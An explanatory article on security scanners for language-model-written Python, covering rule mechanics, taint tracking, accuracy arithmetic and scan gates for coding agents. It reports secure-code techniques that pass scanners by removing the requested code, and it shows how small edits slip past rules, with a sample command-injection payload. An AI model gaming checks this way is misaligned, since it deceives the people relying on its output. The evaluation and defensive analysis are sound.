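# Static analysis of code written by language models: what security scanners catch, miss and wrongly flag

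## How a scanner finds a weakness in Python, and how its results are scored

Static analysis is the examination of a program's source code without running it. When used for security, it is usually called static application security testing, or SAST. SAST tools, or *scanners*, read source files and report places where the code resembles a known kind of mistake. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL are widely used scanners for Python, and ShellCheck is one for shell scripts. All four are older than the practice of having language models write software. Researchers now run them on model-written programs to estimate how many are insecure, and software teams run them to keep insecure programs out of use. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) says automatic checks are needed because models write a growing share of code and people review less of it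 before it joins a project.

A scanner works from *rules*, each describing one code pattern or one route that data can take through a program. When a rule matches, the scanner reports a *finding*, with a line number, a message and usually a severity. Most security rules also carry a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of weakness types, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection or CWE-78 for operating-system command injection. A scan with no findings is a *clean scan*. Without knowing how scanners analyze code, it is hard to judge how much a finding or a clean scan should change anyone's belief that a program is secure.

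### A handler with a hole in it

The function below is the kind of code a model writes when asked for a web page that checks whether a server is reachable. It uses Django, a popular Python framework for websites.

```python
import subprocess
from django.http import HttpResponse

def ping(request):
    host = request.GET.get("host")
    result = subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True,
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
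    return HttpResponse(result.stdout)
```

When a visitor opens the page with `host=example.org` in the address, Django puts `example.org` into `request.GET`, and the function adds it to the end of a `ping` command. Because of `shell=True`, Python passes the command to a shell, the program that interprets what people type at a terminal. In a shell, a semicolon separates two commands, so a visitor who sends `example.org; cat /etc/passwd` gets the ping result followed by the server's list of user accounts. A visitor could also send a command that deletes files.

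This is CWE-78. OpenSSF's *CWE-78*, a page in the Open Source Security Foundation's coding guide, has a similar example, in which a method lists a directory and an attacker can insert a second command into the directory name. Writing `subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", host])` fixes the `ping` example because it starts `ping` directly, without a shell, and passes whatever the visitor typed as a single argument.

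### Bandit: the shape of one call

Bandit parses each Python file into an abstract syntax tree and then runs small checking programs, called plugins, against its nodes. The tree is the program's grammar laid out as nested boxes: a function contains statements, a statement contains a call, a call contains arguments. The plugin that matters here has the identifier B602. In its published source, from an older release of Bandit, it goes through three steps on the `ping` function:

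1. The node is a call, and the function's name is `subprocess.run`, one of five process-starting functions on the plugin's list.
2. The call has a keyword argument `shell`, and its value is true.
3. The command itself is not a plain quoted string. It is an addition, so the plugin assigns High severity. A plain string would have produced Low.

B602 does not look at `request` or check whether `host` came from an untrusted user or was set in the code itself. If a programmer stores the fixed text `"uptime"` in a variable and passes that variable to the shell, nobody can inject anything, but B602 still assigns High severity because the command is a variable rather than a quoted string.

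The same simplicity causes misses. The plugin goes on to its third step only if the call has at least one positional argument. Python also lets the command be passed by name, as in `subprocess.run(args="ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)`. This call has the same vulnerability, but the plugin reports nothing.

Bandit also flags the repaired function. Its B603 plugin reports a Low-severity finding for any listed `subprocess` call without a shell, and B607 reports another because `ping` is not a full file path. Anyone who counts every Bandit finding as a vulnerability will therefore count two vulnerabilities in the repaired code. Lunghi and colleagues avoid this by keeping only findings of medium or higher severity and confidence, a setting worth checking for in any study that reports a Bandit count.

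### Semgrep: patterns, then flows

Semgrep rules look like the code they match, with gaps in it. The closest counterpart to B602 is Semgrep's *python.lang.security.audit.subprocess-shell-true.subprocess-shell-true*, whose metadata link to the Bandit plugin as the original. Shortened, and with comments added, it reads:

```yaml
id: subprocess-shell-true
languages: [python]
severity: ERROR          # an older name for High
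patterns:
  # report a call of this form ...
  - pattern: subprocess.$FUNC(..., shell=True, ...)
  # ... unless the command is a fixed string
  - pattern-not: subprocess.$FUNC("...", shell=True, ...)
```

The metavariable `$FUNC` stands for any name, so one line covers `run`, `call`, `Popen` and the rest. The bare ellipsis `...` matches any number of arguments, while `"..."` in quotation marks matches any fixed string. The `pattern-not` line excludes the harmless cases. Semgrep also works out simple constants before it matches, so this line should also exclude the case with the `"uptime"` variable, which Bandit flags.

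The full rule also includes an automatic fix that changes `True` to `False`. This fix removes the finding on the `ping` function but breaks the page, because without a shell Python looks for a program whose entire name is `ping -c 1 example.org`. Semgrep's guidance on command injection includes a similar case, `echo $HOME`, which works with a shell and throws an error without one.

So far this is still pattern matching on one call. *Taint analysis* goes further and tracks whether data that an attacker controls can reach a dangerous operation. Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview* sets out the parts. A *source* is a place where untrusted data enters. A *sink* is an operation where such data does harm. A *sanitizer* is code that makes the data safe on the way. Between source and sink the taint spreads by default through assignments, operators and function calls, and users of the paid version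 can declare further routes, which Semgrep calls propagators. The rule that fits a Django handler is Semgrep's *python.django.security.injection.command.subprocess-injection.subprocess-injection*. The version here leaves out some of its sinks:

```yaml
id: subprocess-injection
mode: taint
severity: ERROR
pattern-sources:         # a function parameter ...
  - patterns:
      - pattern-inside: |
          def $FUNC(..., $REQUEST, ...):
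            ...
      - focus-metavariable: $REQUEST
      # ... but only if its name is "request"
      - metavariable-pattern:
          metavariable: $REQUEST
          pattern: request
pattern-sinks:           # starting another program
  - patterns:
      - pattern: subprocess.$FUNC(...)
      # fixed command, or fixed program name: ignore
      - pattern-not: subprocess.$FUNC("...", ...)
      - pattern-not: subprocess.$FUNC(["...", ...], ...)
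pattern-sanitizers:      # a key used in a dictionary lookup
  - patterns:
      - pattern: $DICT[$KEY]
      - focus-metavariable: $KEY
```

In the `ping` function, Semgrep first marks the parameter `request` as tainted. The call `request.GET.get("host")` takes its value from a tainted object, so `host` becomes tainted, and so does the string built by concatenation. `ping` then passes that string to a call that matches the sink, and Semgrep reports the finding with a trace of the path the tainted data took.

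The rule relies on several guesses about how people write code. It treats any parameter named `request` as a source, so it misses the same weakness in a handler that begins `def ping(req):`. It treats a dictionary lookup as a sanitizer because a common safe design uses a lookup table to turn the visitor's choice into a fixed command, so that `p` becomes `ping` and anything else fails. But any dictionary matches the pattern, including one whose values came from other visitors.

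This rule's sanitizers don't include `shlex.quote`, Python's standard function for quoting text so that a shell treats it as one harmless word. Semgrep's related rule for AWS Lambda functions, *python.aws-lambda.security.dangerous-subprocess-use.dangerous-subprocess-use*, does include it. That rule also accepts `shlex.split` as a sanitizer, which is too lenient because `shlex.split` only cuts a string into pieces. With `shell=True` on Linux, the shell still executes the first piece, so an attacker who controls the string controls the command.

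### What the free engine covers

How far Semgrep can follow tainted data depends on the edition. According to Semgrep's comparison of its products, the free Community Edition follows it within a single function, while the commercial product, Semgrep Code, follows it across functions by default and across files as an option. Semgrep's *Perform cross-file analysis* gives some conditions for that option. A rule must include the line `interfile: true`. If a scan uses more than 5 GB of memory in preparation, or runs longer than three hours, the tool falls back to analyzing one file at a time. Cross-file analysis currently runs only on scans of a whole project, not on scans of a pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval). Many teams put their blocking check on pull requests, so that check runs without the cross-file analysis they pay for.

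Opengrep is a copy of Semgrep that other developers now maintain separately. According to Aikido, a security company that backs it, Opengrep offers free taint analysis across functions within a file.

A few small edits to the `ping` function make the rules give different results. The results in this table come from reading the plugins and the two Semgrep rules, not from running the tools.

| Version of the function | Can a visitor inject a command? | Bandit's shell plugins | Semgrep search rule | Semgrep taint rule, free engine |
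|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | Yes | High | Finding | Finding |
| Command passed by name, as `args=` | Yes | Nothing | Finding | Finding |
| Parameter renamed to `req` | Yes | High | Finding | Nothing |
| Shell call moved into a helper function | Yes | High | Finding | Nothing |
| `host` wrapped in `shlex.quote` | No | High | Finding | Finding |
| Fixed command held in a variable | No | High | Nothing | Nothing |
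| List of arguments, no shell | No | Low, twice | Nothing | Nothing |

The crude search rule does best here. It matches all four holes and raises one false alarm, while the more sophisticated taint rule misses two. That ranking would not hold in a large collection of build scripts, where programmers often pass their own variables to a shell. The search rule would flag every such call, and the taint rule would flag almost none.

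### CodeQL: a database and a query

GitHub's CodeQL first turns the whole code base into a database, then runs each rule as a query over that database (*CodeQL for Python*). A query can check single calls, as Bandit does, but the security queries mostly track how data flows through the code.

CodeQL's ordinary data flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, whereas its taint tracking also continues through steps that change the value but keep its influence. In GitHub's example, `y = x + 1`, ordinary data flow analysis stops at `x` and taint tracking continues to `y`. Finding the weakness in the `ping` function requires taint tracking because the dangerous string is built from `host`.

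The other choice is how far to follow the data. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python* distinguishes local flow, within one function, from global flow, across the entire program. A global query must define its sources and sinks. It can also define barriers, which act as sanitizers, and extra steps for flow that the library does not model.

CodeQL's library already defines much of what a query for command injection needs. The class `RemoteFlowSource` stands for data from the network, and `SystemCommandExecution` for code that runs an operating-system command. Whether a parameter counts as a source therefore depends on whether the library models the web framework and recognises the function as a request handler, not on the parameter's name. A global query can still trace the data to the shell call when that call moves into a helper function, even one in another file.

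GitHub says that global analysis is less precise than local analysis and usually takes far more time and memory. Python makes global analysis harder because a program can choose which function to call while it runs, or build new code from text with `eval`. The scanner therefore has to partly estimate which functions call which, and a wrong estimate can make it miss a real data flow or report a false one.

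Severity also means something different in each of the three tools. B602 bases it on the form of an argument. In Semgrep, the rule's author assigns it, on a scale that is now Critical, High, Medium and Low. GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning* (2021) explains that GitHub gathers the publicly catalogued vulnerabilities of the same CWE type, takes the 75th percentile of their scores on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, and labels the result High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. A High label from CodeQL therefore reflects how severe such weaknesses have tended to be in other software, not whether this particular line in this program is exploitable.

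### Why every rule set is a trade

Better rules would correct several rows of the table above, but no rules could correct every such table. This is because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run for ever.

No scanner for command injection can always return an answer, miss nothing and raise no false alarms. To see why, suppose such a scanner existed, and let P be any program that makes no shell calls. If we add a line at the end of P that passes a visitor's text to a shell, the combined program is vulnerable if P finishes, but not if P runs for ever, because the added line then never runs. The scanner's answer would therefore tell us whether P finishes, and Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what programs do when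 they run.

A scanner therefore has to compromise. It can report every flow that it cannot rule out and accept false alarms, or report only the flows that it can establish and accept misses. It can also stop without an answer on hard programs. Practical tools mix these policies rule by rule. Each `pattern-not` line or sanitizer in a rule removes some false alarms but may also hide a real hole.

In practice, most misses have simpler causes than the theorem, such as a source with an unexpected name or a flow that crosses a function boundary. Semgrep warns on the download page for its free edition that this edition "will miss many true positives" because of flows that cross function boundaries. Some weaknesses leave no pattern to match. For example, if a handler deletes a file without checking that the requester owns it, each line can still be correct on its own. Lunghi and colleagues list missing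 authorization checks and business logic flaws among the things pattern rules cannot detect.

### Counting hits and misses

Scoring a scanner requires a verdict, independent of the scanner, on whether each program is vulnerable. The source of that verdict, called the *security oracle*, can be a working exploit, a security test or an expert's label. Lunghi and colleagues use a different oracle for each of their three collections of programming tasks: prepared security tests for one, live attacks on the running server for another, and a language model, whose judgments they checked against human ones, for the third.

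Suppose a team collects 200 programs from a language model, runs a scanner over them and has an oracle judge each one. The counts here are invented.

| | Insecure, by the oracle | Secure, by the oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner reports a finding | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Clean scan | 24 | 126 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The 14 secure programs that the scanner flags are *false positives*, or false alarms. The 24 insecure programs that it doesn't flag are *false negatives*, or misses. *Precision* is the share of flagged programs that are insecure (36 of 50, or 72%). *Recall* is the share of insecure programs that the scanner flags (36 of 60, or 60%). The *base rate* is the share of all programs that are insecure (60 of 200, or 30%).

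Before the scan, a program drawn from this sample has a 30% chance of being insecure. That chance rises to 72% after a finding and falls to 16% (24 in 150) after a clean scan. A clean scan is useful because it roughly halves the risk, but it doesn't guarantee that a program is secure.

The same calculation can be done with odds. This scanner flags 60% of insecure programs and 10% of secure ones (14 of 140), so a finding multiplies the odds that a program is insecure by 60/10, or 6. A clean scan multiplies them by 40/90, or about 0.44. Starting odds of 3 to 7 become 18 to 7 after a finding, which is again a probability of 72%.

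The odds form shows how much the results depend on the base rate. If the same scanner checks 200 programs of which only 10 are insecure, it flags 6 of those 10 and 19 of the 190 secure ones. Precision falls from 72% to 24% because fewer of the programs are insecure. Of the 175 programs that scan clean, only 4, about 2%, are insecure, mostly because so few were insecure to begin with. A precision figure from one collection of programs therefore does not transfer to another unless the base rates are similar, and a low rate of insecure programs among clean scans may have little to do with the scanner. Measured precision and recall for model-written code vary a good deal, partly for this reason.

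Published figures also depend on whether a study counts programs or findings. Nine false findings in a single program affect the results much more when findings are counted. Counting by program can also credit a scanner for a vulnerability it missed. If a scanner flags a handler for a harmless setting, but the actual vulnerability is a missing check elsewhere in the program, the program still counts as a correct detection. Requiring the finding to name the same CWE as the oracle prevents most of these errors.

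The oracle can also be wrong. A program that resists every attack tried counts as secure, even if it has other vulnerabilities.

### Where a scan can run

A scanner can apply the same rules at several points between the model writing its first line of code and the program going into use. Weaknesses found earlier are easier to fix, but an earlier scan has less code to analyze.

The earliest a scanner can run is while the model is still generating code. Lunghi and colleagues built a harness that runs Semgrep with 225 rules each time a model completes a line, if the text so far is valid Python. When a rule matches, the harness deletes the flagged line and everything after it, gives the model the finding and lets it continue. With the `ping` function, this would happen as soon as the model closed the brackets of the `subprocess.run` call. At that stage, even an engine that can follow flows across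 functions can't detect a flow that runs through a function the model has not written yet.

A scanner can also run on a finished file or snippet. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) run Bandit on each completed piece of code, along with Pylint, which checks Python for errors and style. They insert the findings into the code at the relevant lines and ask the model to fix them. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well. The score counts a high-severity security finding ten times as heavily as a style complaint, and a version that fails the functional tests cannot replace one that passes.

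The next positions are ones that software teams used long before models wrote code. Scanners run in the programmer's editor or as a pre-commit check, which runs when someone saves a change to the project's history. They run again at the pull request, usually on a server that tests every proposed change. A *gate* is a check that blocks code until the code passes. The pull request is a good place for one because the project can refuse the change before anyone depends on it. According to GitHub's 2021 account, a CodeQL finding of High or Critical severity fails the pull request check by default. Semgrep's commercial product lets a team first monitor a new rule's findings silently, then have the rule post comments, and only later have it help block changes.

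The last chance to scan code is just before it runs. This matters for agents, which are language models that write a script and run it in the same session, often without a commit or pull request in between. A check that can block the script at this point has to finish within seconds and has only the script to analyze. Much of what agents run is also shell commands rather than Python, and Semgrep lists its support for Bash, the most common shell language, as experimental.

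## The case for scanning all generated code

Several companies want scanners to check all code written by language models, partly because there is so much of it. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) says AI writes roughly half of all committed code, but Veracode's *Managing LLM Code Security at Scale with Hybrid SAST* gives that figure only for teams that have adopted AI coding tools. Either way, code arrives faster than people can read it. Help Net Security's *Semgrep Multimodal brings AI reasoning and rule-based analysis to code security* reports Semgrep's claim that some security teams face hundreds of pull requests a day, so a team that fixes 95% of its critical issues can still have hundreds left.

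The code is not getting much safer either. Veracode has tested more than 100 models, and on average 56% of their outputs pass its security tests, about the same as a year earlier. For Python the figure is 63%. Veracode tested the models without security instructions or human review, so the code that reaches real projects may be safer. But if the insecure share stays flat while the amount of code grows, roughly the same number of reviewers will have more weaknesses to find.

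A scanner can keep up with generated code, and it gives the same answer every time it applies the same rules to the same code. Each finding traces to a specific rule and line, so a company can enforce a policy and show an auditor that it did. Veracode overstates this when it claims that a SQL injection check passes because the tool "verified every path from user input to query execution". No scanner can do that for every program, and a rule that misses a weakness once will miss it every time. But once a team discovers the miss, a better rule fixes it for all future code, which is an advantage over a tired reviewer's mistakes.

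Rules also suit mistakes that look much the same wherever they occur, such as building a database query by joining strings or calling `eval` on user input. There is some reason to expect models to make these mistakes. In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) found that the better coders among seven models of that time tended to write more insecure code. They suspect that models that learn more from public code also pick up more of its insecure practices. If so, rules written for human mistakes should also catch many of the models' mistakes.

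Supporters of scanning all generated code argue that a partial check that takes almost no resources to run is better than no check, because people and slower tools no longer have to find the weaknesses it removes. None of them claims that rules catch everything. Veracode concedes that a missing authorization check leaves "no wrong pattern to match".

### How CodeShield works

Meta's CodeShield applies this argument by scanning code as the model generates it. Meta released it alongside its Llama 3 models and now includes it in LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guards for AI agents that Meta also uses in production. The paper *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes two other guards that look for attacks on the agent itself. PromptGuard 2 detects text written to override a model's instructions, and AlignmentCheck checks the agent's reasoning for signs that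 someone has redirected it.

CodeShield's rules come from a library called the Insecure Code Detector. The 2023 version that Bhatt and colleagues describe has 189 rules for 50 CWE types in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Rust, Python, Java and PHP. Many are Semgrep rules. Others are regular expressions, which match patterns of characters, such as `eval` followed by an opening bracket. Regular expressions work even on fragments that no parser accepts, which is useful because models often return fragments. These rules do not cover shell scripts, such as those written in Bash.

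A scan goes through these steps:

1. The application sends the model's output to CodeShield before a user sees it or an agent adds it to a project.
2. The first tier runs quick pattern matching and light static analysis, which takes about 60 milliseconds. If nothing looks suspicious, the code goes through.
3. If something does, the second tier runs a fuller analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average.
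4. The application then blocks the code or shows a warning, depending on how its developers configured it.

Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the first tier settles about 90% of inputs in Meta's production systems, usually in under 70 milliseconds. Meta's description of *CodeShield* on PyPI, the Python package repository, gives a higher figure of over 98% of traffic. At either rate, most users would hardly notice the delay. The drawback is that the second tier checks only code the first tier has flagged, so it can clear a false alarm but can't catch anything the first tier missed.

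Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate the process with an agent that has to add a filter for users' email domains. The agent copies code from a popular web post that builds the database query by joining strings. The post isn't an attack, so PromptGuard has nothing to detect. CodeShield flags the risky query and rejects the change, and the agent retries until it produces a parameterized query, which passes user input to the database separately from the command. They conclude that "unsafe code never lands", but their own accuracy figures contradict this.

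### What Meta's accuracy figures measure

The detector has a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, so it misses about a fifth of the insecure code. Chennabasappa and colleagues take these numbers from *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), but Bhatt and colleagues had already published them in December 2023. The numbers come from a single test, in which Meta's researchers labelled 50 model outputs per language by hand as secure or insecure, then compared their labels with the detector's results.

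Bhatt and colleagues built their prompts from insecure lines that the detector had found in open-source code. For one set of tests, they gave the model the ten lines before each insecure line and asked it to continue. For the other, a model turned the surrounding code into an instruction. Every test therefore started from a weakness that the detector already had a rule for, and the 79% measures how often it catches roughly those same weaknesses when a model writes them. The tests include few weaknesses without a rule, so recall over all weaknesses is probably lower.

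Under these labels, a flagged line can also count as a correct detection even if no attacker could exploit it. Bhatt and colleagues say the detector is meant to find insecure coding practices rather than specific vulnerabilities.

Even so, the numbers support the claim that a partial check is worth having. Across the benchmark, the detector flagged about 30% of the models' outputs. Take 1,000 outputs and apply the published figures:

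- The detector flags 300 outputs, of which 288 are insecure.
- If those 288 are 79% of the insecure outputs, there are about 365 in total, and 77 get through.
- Of the 700 outputs that scan clean, 11% are insecure, compared with 36% of all outputs before the scan.

This estimate is rough because the 30% comes from the whole benchmark and the other two figures from the small labelled sample. But cutting the risk by more than two thirds in a fraction of a second is worthwhile if the reduction holds up outside the benchmark. Wan and colleagues say CodeShield is "not a panacea" and recommend further static analysis, and tests that run the program, before code ships.

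### The scans that coding agents now get

GitHub has made scanning the default for agents that work inside its repositories. It started with its own Copilot agent in October 2025 and announced the same checks for outside agents, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, in *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). GitHub runs CodeQL on the new code and searches it for secrets such as passwords and access keys. It also compares newly added packages with a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities. If a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalizing the pull request. For Copilot's pull requests, GitHub still requires a person to review and merge the change.

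GitHub says these checks have prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October 2025. That count is weak evidence of how well CodeQL performs, because it combines leaked keys with flaws in code, and GitHub gives neither the number of changes scanned nor the number of false alarms. The checks are free and on by default, but administrators can switch them off. *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) gives slow CodeQL analysis as a reason to do so, which suggests that scanning a large project may cause a noticeable delay.

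Once Semgrep's product for agents, Guardian, is installed, a *hook* can start a scan whenever the agent writes or edits a file. A hook is a command that the coding tool runs automatically at a set point. In *Semgrep × Cursor Hooks*, Semgrep (2025) argues for using hooks because security can't depend on a "stochastic AI" remembering to run a scan. In the code editor Cursor, one hook records which files the agent changed and another scans them all when the agent finishes.

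For tools that did not offer such a hook, an earlier version of Semgrep's setup guide relied on the agent to call the scanner, a dependence that Semgrep wanted to avoid. Semgrep now says that Guardian returns the findings and the agent "decides whether to regenerate the code", so a team that wants to block insecure code still needs a later check that does so. Semgrep presents Guardian as an addition to the scans that run on a project's server.

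Veracode offers scanning that customers add to their own workflow. Its slogan for generated code is "scan it, fix it, and never ship it blind". It recommends building security checks into agents' work and using its tools to repair code and block dangerous packages.

GitHub, Semgrep and Veracode sell scanners, and they earn more if customers decide to scan every line. That is a reason to want independent measurements, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Meta gives CodeShield away, but Meta's own researchers measured its accuracy.

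Anthropic, whose main business is models, also uses simple rules to check generated code. Its optional plugin for the coding agent Claude Code, described in *Catch security issues as Claude writes code*, checks each edit for risky text such as `eval(`, `os.system` and `pickle`. The check uses no model and adds no usage cost. A match adds a warning that Claude receives at its next step, but doesn't block the edit. The plugin then uses models for deeper reviews, and Anthropic still lists existing static analysis tools as a later layer.

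### Seconds against hours

The clearest evidence that scanning takes little effort comes from *Beyond Static Guarantees* by Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), who ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security datasets. They then spent far more effort on the files that came out clean. A model examined each clean file for possible weaknesses, and a second agent tried to exploit each weakness in an isolated container.

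| Stage | What it checked | Time | Model tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit and Semgrep | 1,355 files | 77 seconds | None |
| Model looks for weaknesses | 654 clean files | 10.5 hours | 24.6 million |
| Agent tries to exploit them | 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files | 18.2 hours | 71.7 million |

The scan took about 0.06 seconds per file. The two model stages took about 28.7 hours and used about 96 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for). That works out to more than two and a half minutes and about 147,000 tokens for each of the 654 clean files.

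Part of the gap exists because Pourleyli and colleagues ran both model stages five times and took a majority vote. A single pass would take roughly a fifth as long, which is still several hundred times the scanning time per file. Running many files at once would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce token use. The slower stages also do a different job, and they produced working exploits for some files that had scanned clean.

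Pourleyli and colleagues call static analysis an "efficient first-line filter" because it removed 701 files in negligible time. But they counted a file as flagged if either tool reported anything, at any severity. Under that rule, even the repaired `ping` function would count as flagged. They also didn't check whether the 701 files were insecure, so the study shows that the filter is fast but not how many of its flags were correct.

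The price difference is still a good reason to scan first, because even a small cost per file adds up in a large codebase. Veracode cites the Government of Alberta, which used Claude to check 466 million lines of code. A rules engine flagged known patterns, and Claude then reviewed the flags.

### What would make the scan worth its cost

Scanning takes machine time, and someone also has to deal with the findings. Supporters rightly point out that when an agent does this, a false alarm uses some tokens and perhaps leads to a needless edit, but doesn't take up an engineer's morning. This argument is weaker when a finding blocks a change and a person has to decide whether to override it.

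How often that happens depends on what share of outputs are insecure. In the CodeShield estimate above, the detector catches 79% of insecure outputs and wrongly flags about 2% of secure ones. If those rates held in a project where only 5% of outputs were insecure, then out of 1,000 outputs the detector would catch about 40 of the 50 insecure ones and wrongly flag 18 others. Nearly a third of its findings would be false alarms, compared with 4% on the benchmark. If only 1% of outputs were insecure, about 70% of its findings would be false alarms.

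The case for scanning all generated code depends on scanners catching a large share of the serious weaknesses in code that models write for ordinary tasks, as well as in benchmarks. A scanner could catch hundreds of outdated hash functions and still miss a command injection that gives an attacker control of the server. False alarms must also be few enough that teams keep the scan switched on.

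## The case that a clean scan proves little

Many researchers who measure the security of generated code doubt that scanners catch most of its serious weaknesses. They argue that only a working exploit, a security test or an expert's review can show whether a program is secure, and that a clean scan mostly shows that no rule matched. They also criticize their own field, where for several years researchers graded language models with scanners and published the results as rates of secure code.

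### How scanners came to grade models

GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2021. Two months later, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues published the first systematic test of the security of its code, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping at a point where a careless completion would introduce one particular CWE, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 usable programs that resulted were vulnerable. One of the 89 was a Python web page that pings an address the visitor supplies, much like the `ping` function above. Copilot produced 23 usable completions of it, and 15 of them allowed command injection.

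In the main experiment, Pearce and colleagues used CodeQL to judge 40 of the 54 tasks and judged the other 14 by hand, including those on missing authentication and badly stored passwords. They checked each program only for the CWE its task was designed around, so if a login page had two different weaknesses, they could count only one. They didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the weakness or whether the program worked, so Copilot's score stayed the same if it wrote a query that changed a database record it was supposed to delete.

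The researchers also took just over half of the 54 tasks from CodeQL's own examples, which they preferred because CodeQL could evaluate them without further work. The 40% figure therefore shows how often an early version of Copilot wrote insecure code on tasks designed to elicit it, many of which involved weaknesses CodeQL already had a rule for. It isn't an estimate of how much ordinary generated code is insecure.

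Later studies tested different models but often still used scanners to assess the code. SecurityEval, a set of short security-related tasks, relies on CodeQL, and other researchers have scored generated code with Bandit. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) ran CodeQL, Snyk Code and Meta's CodeShield on C and C++ programs from ten models. Scans appeal to researchers because they are fast and inexpensive.

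### The rate depends on the rules

A scanner can only detect weaknesses that its rules describe. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave seven AI tools 81 Python tasks designed to provoke 12 CWEs. CodeQL found no instances of six of those CWEs, and it had no query for three of the six. The six account for 45 of the 81 tasks, so with CodeQL alone, the study would have reported that more than half of the tasks never produced the weakness they targeted.

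A count of zero may mean that the code was safe or that the rules didn't fit it. Morkonda and colleagues filled the gap by asking GPT-4o to look for the six missing CWEs, but GPT-4o was also one of the seven tools under test, so it was checking some of its own code.

Even a rule for the right CWE can depend on small details in the code. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examines the CodeQL rule that SecurityEval uses for a task about redirecting visitors only to approved websites. The rule looks for unsafe checks that use Python's `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`, such as `"example.com" in url`, which also accepts `evil.net/?x=example.com`. Writing the same check as `url.find("example.com") != -1` has the same flaw but uses none of those three forms. In the paper's comparison, the rule catches two insecure versions, misses two others that differ only slightly and flags a secure one.

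Scanners can also miss vulnerabilities when code is incomplete. Peng and colleagues reran the analyzer associated with CyberSecEval, Meta's benchmark, on 1,916 samples that the benchmark lists as vulnerable. It flagged only 562, because many of the samples were fragments with syntax errors or missing dependencies.

The choice of scanner can change a result more than the choice of model. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) ran three scanners on the same Python programs. The programs were written by a version of Qwen2.5-Coder retrained with SafeCoder, a technique for making models write secure code. CodeQL found nothing in 99% of the programs, Bandit in 75%, and Bearer, another open-source scanner, in 65%.

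The lowest of these numbers isn't necessarily the most accurate. Bearer reported 200 uses of a weak or broken cryptographic algorithm, but a weak hash does little harm if a program only uses it to spot duplicate files. The highest number is weak evidence of security, though, because a clean scan can barely change the estimated risk when the scanner flags almost nothing. CodeQL flagged about 1.2% of these programs. If 30% were really insecure, 29% of the programs that scanned clean would still be insecure even if every CodeQL finding was right.

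Dai and colleagues also drew 44 programs at random from another model's output and read them by hand. Each of the three scanners missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them. In a separate example, a generated function runs whatever shell script its caller supplies. CodeQL reports nothing, even with its extended rules for CWE-78, probably because its query doesn't track ordinary function arguments as sources.

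### Tuning and grading with the same tool

A clean scan proves even less when researchers have already used the same scanner to improve the code. PromSec, one of the techniques that Dai and colleagues re-tested, runs Bandit on a model's code, repairs the code with a second neural network and turns the repaired version into a new prompt. It repeats this until Bandit reports no issues. A clean result at the end shows that the loop worked, but the program may still contain weaknesses that Bandit has no rule for.

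With two of the models, DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral, Bandit's results indicated that PromSec had made the code more secure on one set of tasks. Results from Bearer, a scanner PromSec had not used, indicated that the code had become less secure. Bearer may be wrong, since it also raises false alarms, but the disagreement shows how much a measured gain can depend on the choice of scanner. The same risk arises whenever a team feeds a scanner's findings back to a model, and some of the resulting gains disappear under an independent check.

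On these tasks, CodeQL rated nearly 100% of the code as secure even for unmodified models, so a technique that worked would have scored almost the same as one that did nothing.

### An empty function has no findings

The easiest way to get a clean scan is to write less code. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a model has to create a number of text files in a folder, write a random digit in each and move back to the start of each file. DeepSeek-Coder wrote a working function, but they considered it insecure because it used the folder name without checking it. When they applied a technique called CodeGuard+, the model kept the function's name and inputs, but the new version creates no folder or files and only returns the number of files requested.

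A scanner will find no weakness in an empty file handler, and a study that measures only security will count it as a success. Researchers trying to make models write more secure code usually tested whether their techniques damaged the model's general ability to program, but on a separate set of simpler tasks. A model could therefore write good sorting functions for one test and empty file handlers for the other, and score well on both.

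Dai and colleagues closed this gap by testing function and security on the same programs. They re-tested four techniques from 2023 and 2024 on two collections of more than 1,000 tasks each, mostly in Python. For one model, they then inspected by hand the programs that stopped working after a technique was applied but had no findings afterwards.

| Technique | How it tries to make code secure | Broken programs inspected | Code removed | Nonsense or off-task code |
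|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Trains the model on secure and insecure examples | 69 | 75% | 9% |
| SafeCoder | Also trains the model on both kinds of example | 20 | 60% | 0% |
| CodeGuard+ | Steers the choice of each next token and adds security hints to the prompt | 31 | 68% | 19% |
| PromSec | Rewrites code and prompt until Bandit reports nothing | 63 | 92% | 8% |

Together, the techniques had simply removed the risky code in 143 of these 183 programs. Some output was nonsense, such as repetitions of the word "task". Most of the remaining programs lacked an import, were otherwise incomplete or still had a vulnerability that all three scanners had missed.

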